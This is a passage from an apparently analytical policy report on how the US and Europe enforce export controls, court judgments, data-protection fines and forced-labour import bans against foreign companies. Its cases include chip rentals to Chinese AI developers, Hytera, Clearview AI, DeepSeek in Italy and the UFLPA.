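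The controls have also had mixed effects on China's chip industry. They gave Chinese developers a reason to buy from Huawei, but limits on manufacturing tools made it harder for Huawei to meet demand. A senior American export official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has since been developing a process that could produce AI chips, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments* (2026). American officials responded with letters to Applied Materials, KLA and Lam, the same companies that had left Jinhua.

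### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have also obtained American chips despite the controls. Outsiders can see little of the smuggling, so its scale is uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000.

Renting chips abroad was simpler and, for the most part, apparently legal. BIS had long treated rented computing power as a service, not an export. Since 2023, a Chinese company's branch in Singapore has needed a licence to receive advanced chips, a requirement officials restated in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Malaysian data centre could buy the same chips and rent them to the branch's parent company in Beijing. Megaspeed of Singapore, one such supplier, served Chinese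 customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. American officials suspect it of also diverting chips to China.

Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, modelled the effect of these routes in *Recursive Self-Denial*. In its scenarios for 2027, the United States has about six times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use. The ratio would be twelve if American officials ended smuggling and unlicensed remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. That would halve Chinese firms' computing power, assuming the American total stays about the same. The figures do not show how much of the loss is due to each route.

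Catching evaders also takes political will. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and that a proposed listing then stalled for months. BIS listed Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities on November 23, after the case had become a public scandal. In the compliance condition, a breach that officials know about but do not act on does not count towards *d*.

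### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, closed much of the rental route. Under the rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre in any country needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

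Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 of these chips, or 330 of the newer B200s. In about five months, 750 H100s could complete the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. That would be enough for a good model by 2024 standards, but hardly enough for a leading one today. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large job among several sites, because the rule combines the TPP of data centres that are networked to work as one.

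The licence requirement also applies when an existing data centre changes its customers. An operator that bought chips for European clients needs a licence if it later starts renting a large number of them to a Chinese developer. Centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Officials will judge applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

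Exporters must also get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip licensing on countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

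The legal basis is not entirely secure. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier data centre deals contestable. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would explicitly extend export controls to remote access, but Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that the Senate is still working on its own legislation.

People familiar with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, told Reuters that the company normally leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, calculates that its next flagship, Kimi K4, would then not appear until mid-2027.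 He also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to K4's predecessor.

The sources are anonymous, and the delay is a forecast that assumes a complete cut-off, whereas the rule allows for smaller rentals and for licences. But the length of the delay is plausible. In Rhodium Group's scenario, Chinese firms as a whole would lose about half of their computing supply, which would double the time needed to train a model that takes a fixed amount of computing. The rental market changed at once. The price of an hour on Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and Asian data centres began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones.

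### Making chip access depend on data practices

At present, nothing a Chinese developer does with its training data affects its access to chips. A laboratory that paid for every book would need the same licences as one that trained on pirated books. To use chip controls to enforce training data rules, the United States would have to grant licences to developers that met a data standard and refuse them to the rest.

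BIS has attached such conditions before. In April 2018 it cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken an earlier settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. By July it had paid a $1 billion penalty, replaced its board and accepted outside compliance monitors for ten years, and BIS lifted the ban. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would move towards listing companies whose governments blocked American inspections of how the companies used imported goods. Beijing began allowing more inspections, and in August 2023 BIS removed 27 Chinese entities from its list of unverified buyers. In both cases the Chinese side knew what it had to do and got its supplies back by doing it, an option Jinhua never had.

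Such a bargain might well appeal to a developer in Moonshot's position. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, honouring opt-outs barely reduced models' general ability, while losing overseas chips could double the wait for each new model. Under China's own technical standard, registered developers are already supposed to keep records of what they crawl.

Training data would be much harder to inspect than machinery. A data centre operator knows who is renting its chips and how many, but it usually cannot see what the chips are processing. The developer would therefore have to hand over an index of its training data. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the index was complete, that the data came from where the developer said, and that the model on sale was the one trained on it. They would also have to rule out later training elsewhere. A developer could train a model on approved data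 in Malaysia and then train it further on pirated books in Shenzhen using Huawei chips, since the second step needs far less computing power than the first.

American officials would also need a standard they could defend. It could hardly be a ban on unlicensed copying, given the Justice Department's position on fair use. The use of hacked archives would be easier to target, and some American politicians already want to list companies for distillation.

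Allied governments would have to agree to any standard Washington chose, because companies in their countries supply much of the chipmaking equipment and memory. The Dutch company ASML makes the world's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and Japanese and South Korean companies supply other tools and memory. When the United States restricted its own toolmakers in 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies could at first keep selling, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent that year to 29 per cent in 2023. The Dutch and Japanese governments later tightened their controls, but for security reasons. Japan would find it awkward to refuse tools to a Chinese company because it had trained models in a way that Japanese law expressly permits. Washington could still use the foreign direct product rule to impose its standard, though it would depend on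 local authorities for evidence, as it did when Taiwanese investigators searched UMC.

The threat also weakens as China makes more of its own chips, and Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 allow a rough calculation of how much. The first two rows give American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese firms could use, and the last row assumes the same American total throughout.

| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
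|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 17 | 5 |
| Share of Chinese computing power lost to strict controls | 71% | 40% |

Strict controls combined with fast growth in Chinese chip production would leave Chinese firms with as much computing power relative to the United States as loose controls combined with slow growth. A 40 per cent cut would still hurt, but a developer expecting it has less reason to open its records than one expecting to lose 71 per cent. Each time the United States threatens such a cut, it also gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei.

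Beijing also does not want its developers to depend on American licences. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to build up its own industry. A developer that accepted American inspectors would be trusting Washington to keep supplying it, but in 2025 Washington blocked the H20 chip and then allowed it again within about three months.

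## Judgments against foreign companies in the Hytera and Clearview AI cases

American officials can put a foreign company on the Entity List on suspicion, but a court needs proof. To enforce its ruling, the court must then find something of the company's that it can seize or block. The Chinese radio maker Hytera has paid an American competitor almost $300 million under orders from a court in Chicago. Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photographs of faces from the web, owes European regulators about €105 million, but none of them has reported collecting any of it.

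### The copied radio code

Motorola Solutions, based in Chicago, makes two-way radios for police forces, fire brigades and large businesses. Hytera, based in Shenzhen, was struggling to develop competitive digital radios. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024), Hytera hired three Motorola engineers who had downloaded thousands of files before leaving, including trade secrets and copyrighted source code. It then launched radios that worked just like Motorola's. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026) dates the first recruitment to 2006 and says Hytera competed with the stolen technology until 2020.

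Motorola sued Hytera in 2017. In early 2020 a jury awarded it $765 million, which the trial judge later cut to $543.7 million. In its quarterly accounts, Motorola Solutions (2026) adds $51.1 million in interest, $34.2 million in lawyers' fees and $2.6 million in costs, for a total of $631.6 million. Hytera's two American subsidiaries went into bankruptcy in 2020, so other creditors soon had claims too on the most obvious assets within the court's reach.

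### Sales outside the United States

Hytera sold most of these radios outside the United States. On July 2, 2024, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, decided how much of the income from those sales Motorola could claim, and gave different answers under two statutes.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a company sue over stolen secrets. Faegre Drinker's *Seventh Circuit Confirms Extraterritorial Reach of the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2024) explains that most of the wrongdoing can happen abroad if the defendant did something in the United States to further it. Hytera met this condition by promoting its radios at American trade shows. The owner can then recover damages for all sales worldwide that the theft made possible. The court upheld $407.4 million in damages on this basis.

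Copyright law applied much less broadly abroad. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality* reports that Motorola could claim foreign profits only if they resulted from an infringement inside the United States, which it had not proved. The appeals court told the trial judge to reduce the $136.3 million copyright award, but the judge had not set a new figure by July 2026.

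Some scholars think the court went too far on trade secrets. The judges took the rule about acts in the United States from an older criminal statute on economic espionage and applied it to private lawsuits. Transnational Litigation Blog's *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (2024) argues that doing so conflicts with the Supreme Court's reluctance to apply American law abroad, especially in intellectual property. Another appeals court could therefore decide differently.

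Even if the ruling stands, it will help few owners of training data. A newspaper article on the open web is not a trade secret, so its publisher could rely only on copyright. The ruling matters more for stolen model weights, private datasets and hacked archives.

### The suit in Shenzhen

In July 2022 the trial court ordered Hytera to pay a royalty on every radio it sold that used Motorola's trade secrets: $80.32 for a handset and $378.16 for a repeater (a station that extends a radio's range). Hytera did not pay on time. Urgent Communications' *Judge rules Hytera parent in contempt, proposes to halt two-way-radio sales globally* reports that Judge Martha Pacold threatened to stop all of Hytera's radio sales until the company deposited $49 million. She reasoned that a company about to lose its main source of income would find the money. Motorola received $61 million in these royalties in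 2024.

Hytera had meanwhile redesigned its radios, and in June 2022 it asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that the new H-Series used nothing belonging to Motorola. According to Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, the court took the case in February 2023 and gave Motorola until April 1, 2024 to submit evidence. A judgment in Hytera's favour could have contradicted the Chicago court's decision about the same radios.

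Hytera had been a party to Pacold's case for seven years, so she could give it orders even though she had no authority over the court in Shenzhen. On March 25, 2024, she ordered it to stop pursuing the Chinese suit. Hytera did not stop, and on April 2 she held it in contempt. She banned it from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world, and the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (2024) added a fine of $1 million a day until it obeyed. Hytera also could not rely on any ruling it might obtain in Shenzhen.

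The Chinese orders in WTO case DS611 worked the same way, but their largest fines were about a seventh of what Hytera faced.

Hytera asked the Seventh Circuit to suspend the sanctions. The judges refused on April 6, blaming "self-inflicted wounds", as quoted in Urgent Communications' *Hytera global sales of two-way-radio products still blocked*. The next day the Shenzhen court let Hytera withdraw its suit. Hytera announced the withdrawal on April 8, as Caixin's *Chinese Gadget-Maker Drops Motorola Lawsuit in China* (2024) reports, and its shares fell 10 per cent that day, the most the exchange allows.

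On April 16 the appeals court suspended the sales ban and stopped the fines from growing. Urgent Communications' *Hytera back in business, as appeals court halts sanctions* reports that the court did so because the suit had ended and the sanctions were "now only punitive". Hytera resumed sales at once. Unlike Fujian Jinhua, it knew exactly what it had to do, and the sanctions lasted only two weeks.

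### The guilty plea and the payments

A grand jury charged Hytera and seven of its employees in 2021. One of them, Gee Siong Kok, pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate, while the other six are still wanted. Hytera pleaded guilty in January 2025 to conspiring to steal trade secrets. Legal Newsline's *Chinese firm admits stealing Motorola tech* (2025) reports that the plea agreement allowed a fine of up to $60 million plus restitution.

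On March 5, 2026, Judge John Tharp fined Hytera $50 million and put it on probation for five years. He found that Motorola had lost $214 million in profits but ordered no further restitution, because Hytera's civil payments already covered that loss. Motorola had asked for $290.3 million, according to Shao's *Hytera ordered to pay $50 million in US trade secret case*. As a condition of probation, Hytera must pay at least $100 million a year towards the civil judgment until it is settled, and the fine is due only after that. Motorola has appealed the sentence.

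The Critical Communications Review's *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera* (2026) lists what Motorola has recorded so far:

| Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $15 million | Civil judgment |
| 2024 | $61 million | Royalties on the older radios |
| 2025 | $157 million | Civil judgment |
| January to July 4, 2026 | $60 million | Civil judgment |
| **Total** | **$293 million** | |

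Hytera had paid $232 million of the original award, or 37 per cent. The trade journal's figure of nearly half includes the royalties, which are a separate debt. Motorola received less than the $232 million because withheld tax reduced the 2025 payments to $141 million, as Motorola Solutions' *Commitments and Contingencies* shows.

In July 2026, Hytera still owed between about $260 million and $400 million of the award, before any further interest, depending on how far the judge cuts the copyright damages. At $100 million a year, it would finish paying in 2029 or 2030.

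The timing suggests that the criminal case was a large part of why Hytera paid. Five years after the verdict, Motorola had received only $15 million of the award, and the large payments began in the year Hytera pleaded guilty and was awaiting sentence. Every dollar it paid Motorola reduced the restitution it might owe. But the appeals court had upheld most of the award only six months before the plea, so Hytera may have paid because it no longer had a reason to wait.

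In 2025 the trial court found that Hytera's redesigned radios still used Motorola's secrets and that Hytera owed $59 million in royalties for sales up to March 2024, plus $11 million in interest. Hytera has since reported royalties of about $116 million under that order, but has appealed. At a hearing in mid-2026 the Seventh Circuit judges seemed unsure that the trial court was right, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign*.

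### Clearview's database of faces

Clearview AI, based in New York, collects photographs from social media, news sites and other public pages. Its software turns each face into a list of numbers. When a police officer uploads a picture of a stranger, the software finds faces with similar numbers and shows where they appeared on the web. In 2024 the Dutch regulator put the collection at more than 30 billion photographs. Clearview collected them without asking the people in them, many of whom live in Europe.

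| Authority | Announced | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring its order | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The regulators also ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of their residents' faces and to delete those it had. The Dutch regulator threatened a further €5.1 million in penalties if Clearview did not comply.

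Clearview has no office in Europe and says it has no customers there. The regulators relied on Article 3(2) of the GDPR, which covers companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The French regulator, the CNIL, reasoned that a Clearview search reveals what a person has been doing because it gathers photographs of them and the pages the photographs came from. British law kept the same rule after Brexit.

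A company with a main office in the EU normally deals with one lead regulator. Clearview has no such office, so each national authority could act alone, and several fined it for the same database. The GDPR also required Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators could contact, but it did not.

Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable, and the company did not contest it within the time allowed. But it did appeal the British fine, and a tribunal cancelled it in October 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities the tribunal thought data protection law did not cover.

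The Upper Tribunal reversed this on October 7, 2025. It held that a private company is not exempt from data protection law just because it serves foreign governments. It also interpreted "monitoring" broadly, to include automatically collecting and sorting data for someone else to use later. Britain had taken 41 months to establish that its law applied, and the case then went back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal.

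The broad reading of monitoring could affect AI developers who scrape personal data in Europe without selling anything there. But a language model's developer has a stronger argument than Clearview that it is not monitoring anyone, because its product is not meant to identify people.

### Why an ally's company could refuse

American courts don't collect foreign governments' fines. They therefore didn't help the regulators that fined Clearview, even though the courts are independent and efficient and all five regulators' countries are military allies of the United States. The Supreme Court said in 1825 that no country's courts execute the penal laws of another. A New York statute lets the state's courts enforce many foreign money judgments, but not taxes, fines or other penalties. Most other countries follow the same rule, so a French court would not collect an American regulator's fine either.

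No treaty requires the United States or China to enforce such rulings against their companies. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 requires its members to enforce one another's civil judgments, but it excludes administrative matters, privacy and intellectual property, and neither country has ratified it. The GDPR requires European authorities to seek cooperation with other countries, but it doesn't oblige those countries to cooperate. American agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement, are Clearview customers, so the US government has little reason to help European authorities.

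American plaintiffs have done better. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under Illinois's biometric data law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved another settlement. Clearview had too little cash to pay the people in the photographs, so the settlement gave them a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about $52 million on paper. Clearview made these large concessions where courts could enforce their rulings, but ignored orders about much the same conduct from authorities that had no way to enforce them.

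A private judgment such as Motorola's is more likely than a fine to be enforced abroad, though its chances in China are not good. Chinese courts can recognise a foreign judgment if a treaty requires it or if the other country would recognise Chinese judgments. In 2017, a court in Wuhan enforced a Californian judgment, the first American judgment to be enforced in China. But guidance that the Supreme People's Court published in early 2022 excluded intellectual property judgments from its more generous rules. It also allowed courts to refuse the part of an award that goes well beyond the actual loss. Two-thirds of Motorola's trade secret damages, $271.6 million, were punitive.

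Motorola instead got its money by making it expensive for Hytera to refuse to pay. Hytera sells through distributors in Europe, Asia and Latin America, and the April 2024 ban also applied to distributors and resellers that worked with it. Many of them do business with American companies or banks and would not risk defying an American judge. The court also had power over individuals, since Kok was in its custody or under its orders and the six fugitives risk arrest if they travel to a country that extradites to the United States. Clearview, by contrast, has no distributors or staff in Europe.

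European regulators have looked for targets other than Clearview itself. In 2021 Sweden fined its police authority 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used Clearview. Unlike a foreign company, the police authority can't move outside Swedish jurisdiction. The Dutch regulator warned Dutch organisations to expect heavy fines if they used Clearview, and said it was examining whether the company's directors were personally liable.

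On October 28, 2025, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The Austrian data protection statute allows up to a year in prison for some deliberate misuse of personal data. A complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate, and the United States would be unlikely to extradite its citizens for this. Still, a manager who faced an Austrian warrant could no longer safely travel to Italy, and keeping the company's money in New York would not remove that risk.

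### The compliance condition in both cases

The Shenzhen suit was public, so Hytera's chance of detection in April 2024 (*d* in the condition *d × L > C*) was 1.

The ban covered most of a product line that, according to the South China Morning Post, brought in more than 83 per cent of Hytera's 2022 revenue. That revenue was roughly $800 million, so the line brought in about $660 million, and the banned radios at least half of that, or $330 million. If the ban stopped only half of these sales because Chinese buyers ignored it, and Hytera makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it would lose $66 million in profit a year. The fines would come to $365 million a year. If the court could collect only a quarter of them, Hytera would lose another $91 million, bringing *L* for the first year to $157 million.

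By obeying, Hytera gave up the chance that a Shenzhen ruling would free it from royalties on the new radios. Those royalties cannot be worth more than the $116 million it has since reported, and the chance of avoiding them was surely worth much less, since the Chicago court would not have recognised the ruling. So *C* was below $116 million, and Hytera was better off obeying, even on assumptions that favour defiance.

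The same calculation gives a different result at the time of the theft. Hytera began hiring Motorola's engineers in 2006, and most of the money it has paid came in 2025. To a company that discounts future costs at 8 per cent a year, a dollar due in 19 years is worth about 23 cents, and in 2006 Hytera could also hope that nobody would find out. The case is good evidence that a court can make a foreign company obey a specific order, but weaker evidence that the prospect of a judgment prevents copying.

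For Clearview *d* is also 1, because it advertises its database. Its fines total about €105 million. Nobody outside the company knows what obeying would cost, but Clearview would have to find and remove European faces, which would make its product less useful for identifying visitors to the United States. If obeying would cost €2 million, Clearview should do so if it thinks the chance that somebody will collect the fines in full is above 2 in 105, or 1.9 per cent. Its behaviour suggests that it thinks the chance is lower. Doubling every fine would reduce the threshold to just under 1 per cent, but would make no difference if the true chance is zero.

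The fines may keep Clearview from complying later. Its recurring revenue was reported at about $16 million a year in early 2025, so it owes European regulators more than six years' revenue. If it opened an office in Paris to sell a lawful product, regulators could seize its assets there. A regulator that wanted compliance more than money might do better to offer to cancel its fine if Clearview deleted the data.

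### Italy's order against DeepSeek

On January 28, 2025, a week after the release of the R1 model, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where it stored the data and what it had used for training. The next day, DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30, the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

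The order made the app hard to get, but DeepSeek's models remained available. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and the website still worked for at least some Italians. R1 is also an open-weight model, so Italians could download it from other sites or use it through an American cloud company. DeepSeek's training data remained in the model's parameters wherever the model ran. OpenAI had complied with a similar order in 2023, but it had paying customers in Italy and no free copies of its model in circulation.

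DeepSeek has complied with small, clear demands elsewhere. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the app in February 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed at the end of April. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority closed a separate inquiry after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can be wrong, although DeepSeek had told another Italian authority a year earlier that it did not operate in Italy. A warning label costs almost nothing, so even a modest *L* can secure one. Neither the South Korean regulator nor the Italian competition authority asked DeepSeek to retrain a model or remove anything from its training data, which would have cost far more.

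## Import bans based on how a product was made

Italians could still download DeepSeek's models after their data protection authority acted against the company. A government has more control over physical goods such as shirts and solar panels, because officers can hold them at a port. Since 2022 the United States has used that control to enforce a provenance rule, the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA), which bars goods linked to Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, unless the importer can prove that they involved no forced labour.

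### The reversed burden of proof

American law has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, but it originally exempted goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity. Congress removed this exemption in 2015, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *2025 Updates to the Strategy to Prevent the Importation of Goods* (2025). Customs officers still needed evidence about a particular producer or product, which is very hard to get in Xinjiang. The Chinese government moves Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, into factories and farms through programmes it describes as poverty relief. It denies using forced labour, but outsiders cannot interview the workers freely.

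Congress therefore reversed the burden of proof. Customs officers now presume that forced labour went into anything mined, produced or manufactured "wholly or in part" in Xinjiang, or by a company on the UFLPA Entity List, which is separate from the Commerce Department's list. The Act sets no minimum share, so officers can bar a shirt that contains even a little Xinjiang cotton.

An importer can get its goods released by showing that nothing in them came from Xinjiang or a listed company. Otherwise it must rebut the presumption of forced labour. Steptoe's *Understanding the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act and What Comes Next* explains that the importer must follow the official guidance on checking suppliers, answer all of customs' questions and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that no forced labour was involved. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention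 Act (H.R. 6256)* (2022) notes that when customs grants an exception, it must publish the decision and the evidence it considered within 30 days.

Customs issued new guidance in June 2026. In *New Compliance Tools*, McAllister, Akers and colleagues (2026) report that importers have 30 days to respond when officers only suspect a link to Xinjiang. If officers have established the link, they exclude the goods, and the importer has 180 days to export them, destroy them or protest. Sworn statements and redacted records are unlikely to be enough, and a request for an exception can fail because of a gap in one supplier's records.

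### Tracing cotton and polysilicon

Officers trace goods mainly through paperwork. For a cotton shirt, the importer needs purchase orders, payment records and production records that link the bale to the spinner, the weaver and the garment factory. Records for a solar panel must go back through cells, wafers and polysilicon (the purified silicon in most panels) to the quartz. Officers can also compare quantities, since a mill that bought 100 tonnes of American cotton cannot have sold 150 tonnes of purely American yarn.

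Cotton can also be tested physically. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Importer Due Diligence Should Include Isotopic Testing, CBP Says* describes a method based on isotopes, forms of an element with different atomic weights. Their proportions in a plant depend on local growing conditions, so a laboratory can check whether cotton came from the region its papers name. American customs has three laboratories for this work, but The Seam's *CBP Update Isotopic Testing Guidance* quotes the agency as saying it "does not have the capacity to test all U.S imports". Polysilicon is so heavily purified that checking its origin depends more on documents than on chemical tests.

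Blending makes cotton harder to trace. Reuters' *How firms linked to sanctioned Chinese cotton giant sell clothes* (2026) describes three Vietnamese garment makers that used versions of the name Esquel, a Hong Kong textile group, until 2022. The United States put Esquel on the UFLPA list in November 2024 over allegations that Esquel denies. The three companies kept buying much of its cotton and have since sold at least $5 million of cotton goods to the United States. They also buy from other suppliers, and Reuters could not establish whether any Xinjiang cotton had reached American shops.

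### How many shipments customs stops

By early 2026, customs had reviewed more than 18,000 shipments worth $3.81 billion, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026). That August, Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026) put the value at nearly $4 billion.

Customs now releases a much smaller share of the shipments it stops than it used to. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing* counted 1,608 releases among the first 4,269 shipments, or 37.7 per cent, apparently by mid-2023. Nearly half of the 4,269 were still awaiting a decision, so the share eventually released was probably higher. In the 2025 fiscal year, customs released about 6.5 per cent of the roughly 7,325 shipments it stopped. Denied shipments tend to be lower in value. Figures in RTTNews' *US Bans Chinese Goods Made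 With Forced Labor* imply that by August 2025 they made up about 60 per cent of the shipments stopped but only a quarter of the value.

The number of stops has varied with political priorities, as a letter to the government from DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi (2025) and other members of Congress shows.

| Period | Average shipments stopped per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 334 |
| 2024 | 383 |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | 1,062 |
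| April to August 2025 | 224 |

The legislators cite reports that customs had moved staff to work on President Trump's new tariffs, and that companies were paying less attention to forced labour as a result. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, early figures for the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, show that customs detained many shipments but that their total value fell as it turned to cheaper goods such as car parts. Miller (2026), in *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard*, puts the value at $69 million for the last three months of 2025, or $23 million a month, compared with an average of about $100 million a month over the Act's first three years.

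The government also added 43 companies to the list in the summer of 2026, the first additions since January 2025. Newsroom America reports that it added the genomics company BGI and two related firms in October. The total is now about 190. *China responds to expanded UFLPA Entity List* (Lawler, 2026) reports that China blacklisted six American companies in response to the summer additions. A bipartisan letter published by the Office of Rep. Chris Smith (2026) refers to hundreds more listings awaiting approval.

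Even at its busiest, customs stops very little of what arrives. Members of the U.S. Congress (2024) complained that customs had detained $43 million of textiles, clothing and footwear in the Act's first 15 months, when annual imports were $184 billion. That is about one dollar in 5,000. The chance of detection, *d* in the compliance condition, is therefore small for most shipments. The loss, *L*, can be large, because an importer may lose a whole cargo and pay storage fees for months, and a listed supplier may lose all its American customers.

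### What changed in trade and in Xinjiang

*Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, a review by CSIS, a Washington think tank that wants stricter enforcement, brings together the main studies. RAND, a research institute, found that direct American imports from Xinjiang fell steeply between the Act's signing and early 2023. Imports of other Chinese goods at risk of being made with forced labour fell only slightly, and American companies still had many indirect suppliers with ties to the region. Sheng Lu of the University of Delaware found that the United States imported less cotton clothing from China and sold more raw cotton to countries that make clothes. Tariffs may explain part of that shift.

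Evidence from particular products is more persuasive. Customs began detaining vinyl flooring in March 2023, and imports fell 48 per cent from a year earlier. The BBC had laboratories test tomato paste sold as Italian. Some samples from Britain and the EU contained Chinese tomatoes, which the BBC traced to Xinjiang, but none of the samples from the United States did.

It is much less clear that the Act has helped Uyghur workers. Chinese government reports suggest that officials carried out more than 3 million labour transfers in 2023, well above the previous year. Officials had noticed the pressure, since Xinjiang's party secretary said in March 2025 that American sanctions were "one of the biggest challenges in the region's development". The authorities have removed some checkpoints and released many detainees, but CSIS acknowledges that nobody can separate the Act's influence from other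 causes. The state can also absorb some of the losses. After separate American sanctions on a state conglomerate that helps govern Xinjiang, companies it controlled lost about $129 million in market value, but the conglomerate received lower interest rates and taxes and larger subsidies.

### Split supply chains

Solar manufacturers show why American imports could change so much more than Chinese production. The largest Chinese panel makers set up separate production lines for the United States, using polysilicon from outside China, and kept selling other panels elsewhere. Similarly, in a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 45 per cent of the companies with a shipment detained by customs had sent it to another country.

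Xinjiang's share of global capacity for solar-grade polysilicon fell from about 41 per cent in 2021 to 24.8 per cent in 2025. But its share of Chinese production of metallurgical-grade silicon, the cruder material used to make polysilicon, rose to 53 per cent. Some of the risk therefore moved a step up the supply chain, where records are worse.

An AI developer could split its product even more cheaply, by selling Americans a model trained on documented data and offering everyone else a version trained on whatever it could find. A second full training run the size of DeepSeek's for V3, which used 2.8 million chip-hours, would cost $5.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If the developer did the first 90 per cent of training on permitted data, copied the model and finished the two versions separately, the second version would add only about $560,000, plus the cost of extra testing.

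The American version would comply, but authors would gain little if the developer still used their books to train the version sold elsewhere. American developers would face fairer competition at home, but the same competition as before in Brazil or Indonesia. The developer could also use the unrestricted version to write training text for the documented American one, so a serious rule would have to treat other models as suppliers and require their training records too.

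The United States is trying to stop goods made with forced labour from being sold in other markets instead. Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026) explains that the new Section 301 tariffs on 60 economies followed findings that 54 of them lacked an effective import ban and six did not properly enforce theirs. The EU's ban applies from December 2027, and Canada is strengthening its law. The tariffs may not last, since a group of small businesses has challenged them in court, according to Law360's *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*. A similar coalition on training data would have to include countries such as Japan, whose copyright law allows most of the copying that an import ban would punish.

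### Section 337 and the meaning of "articles"

Customs decides whom to stop under the UFLPA, but under Section 337 of the Tariff Act a private company can ask for an import ban. The US International Trade Commission (ITC), an independent federal agency, hears complaints about imports that infringe patents or copyrights or involve other unfair acts, and usually decides within about 18 months. If the complainant wins, the ITC can issue an exclusion order, which customs enforces. A limited order covers goods from the companies in the case, and a general order covers infringing goods from anyone. The president has 60 days to veto either. Because customs stops the goods themselves, the order can be enforced even if the foreign maker has no American assets to seize.

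In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for ITC cases, upheld an import ban based on conduct in China. Amsted, an American maker of railway wheels, had licensed a secret casting process to Datong, a Chinese company. TianRui, a competitor, hired nine of Datong's employees, and the ITC found that they had passed on the secrets. TianRui argued that American law did not govern what happened in Chinese factories. Two of the three judges held that the ITC was regulating imports and had looked at events in China only to decide whether those imports were unfair. They saw no conflict with Chinese law. Judge Kimberly Moore dissented because the misuse had taken place entirely abroad.

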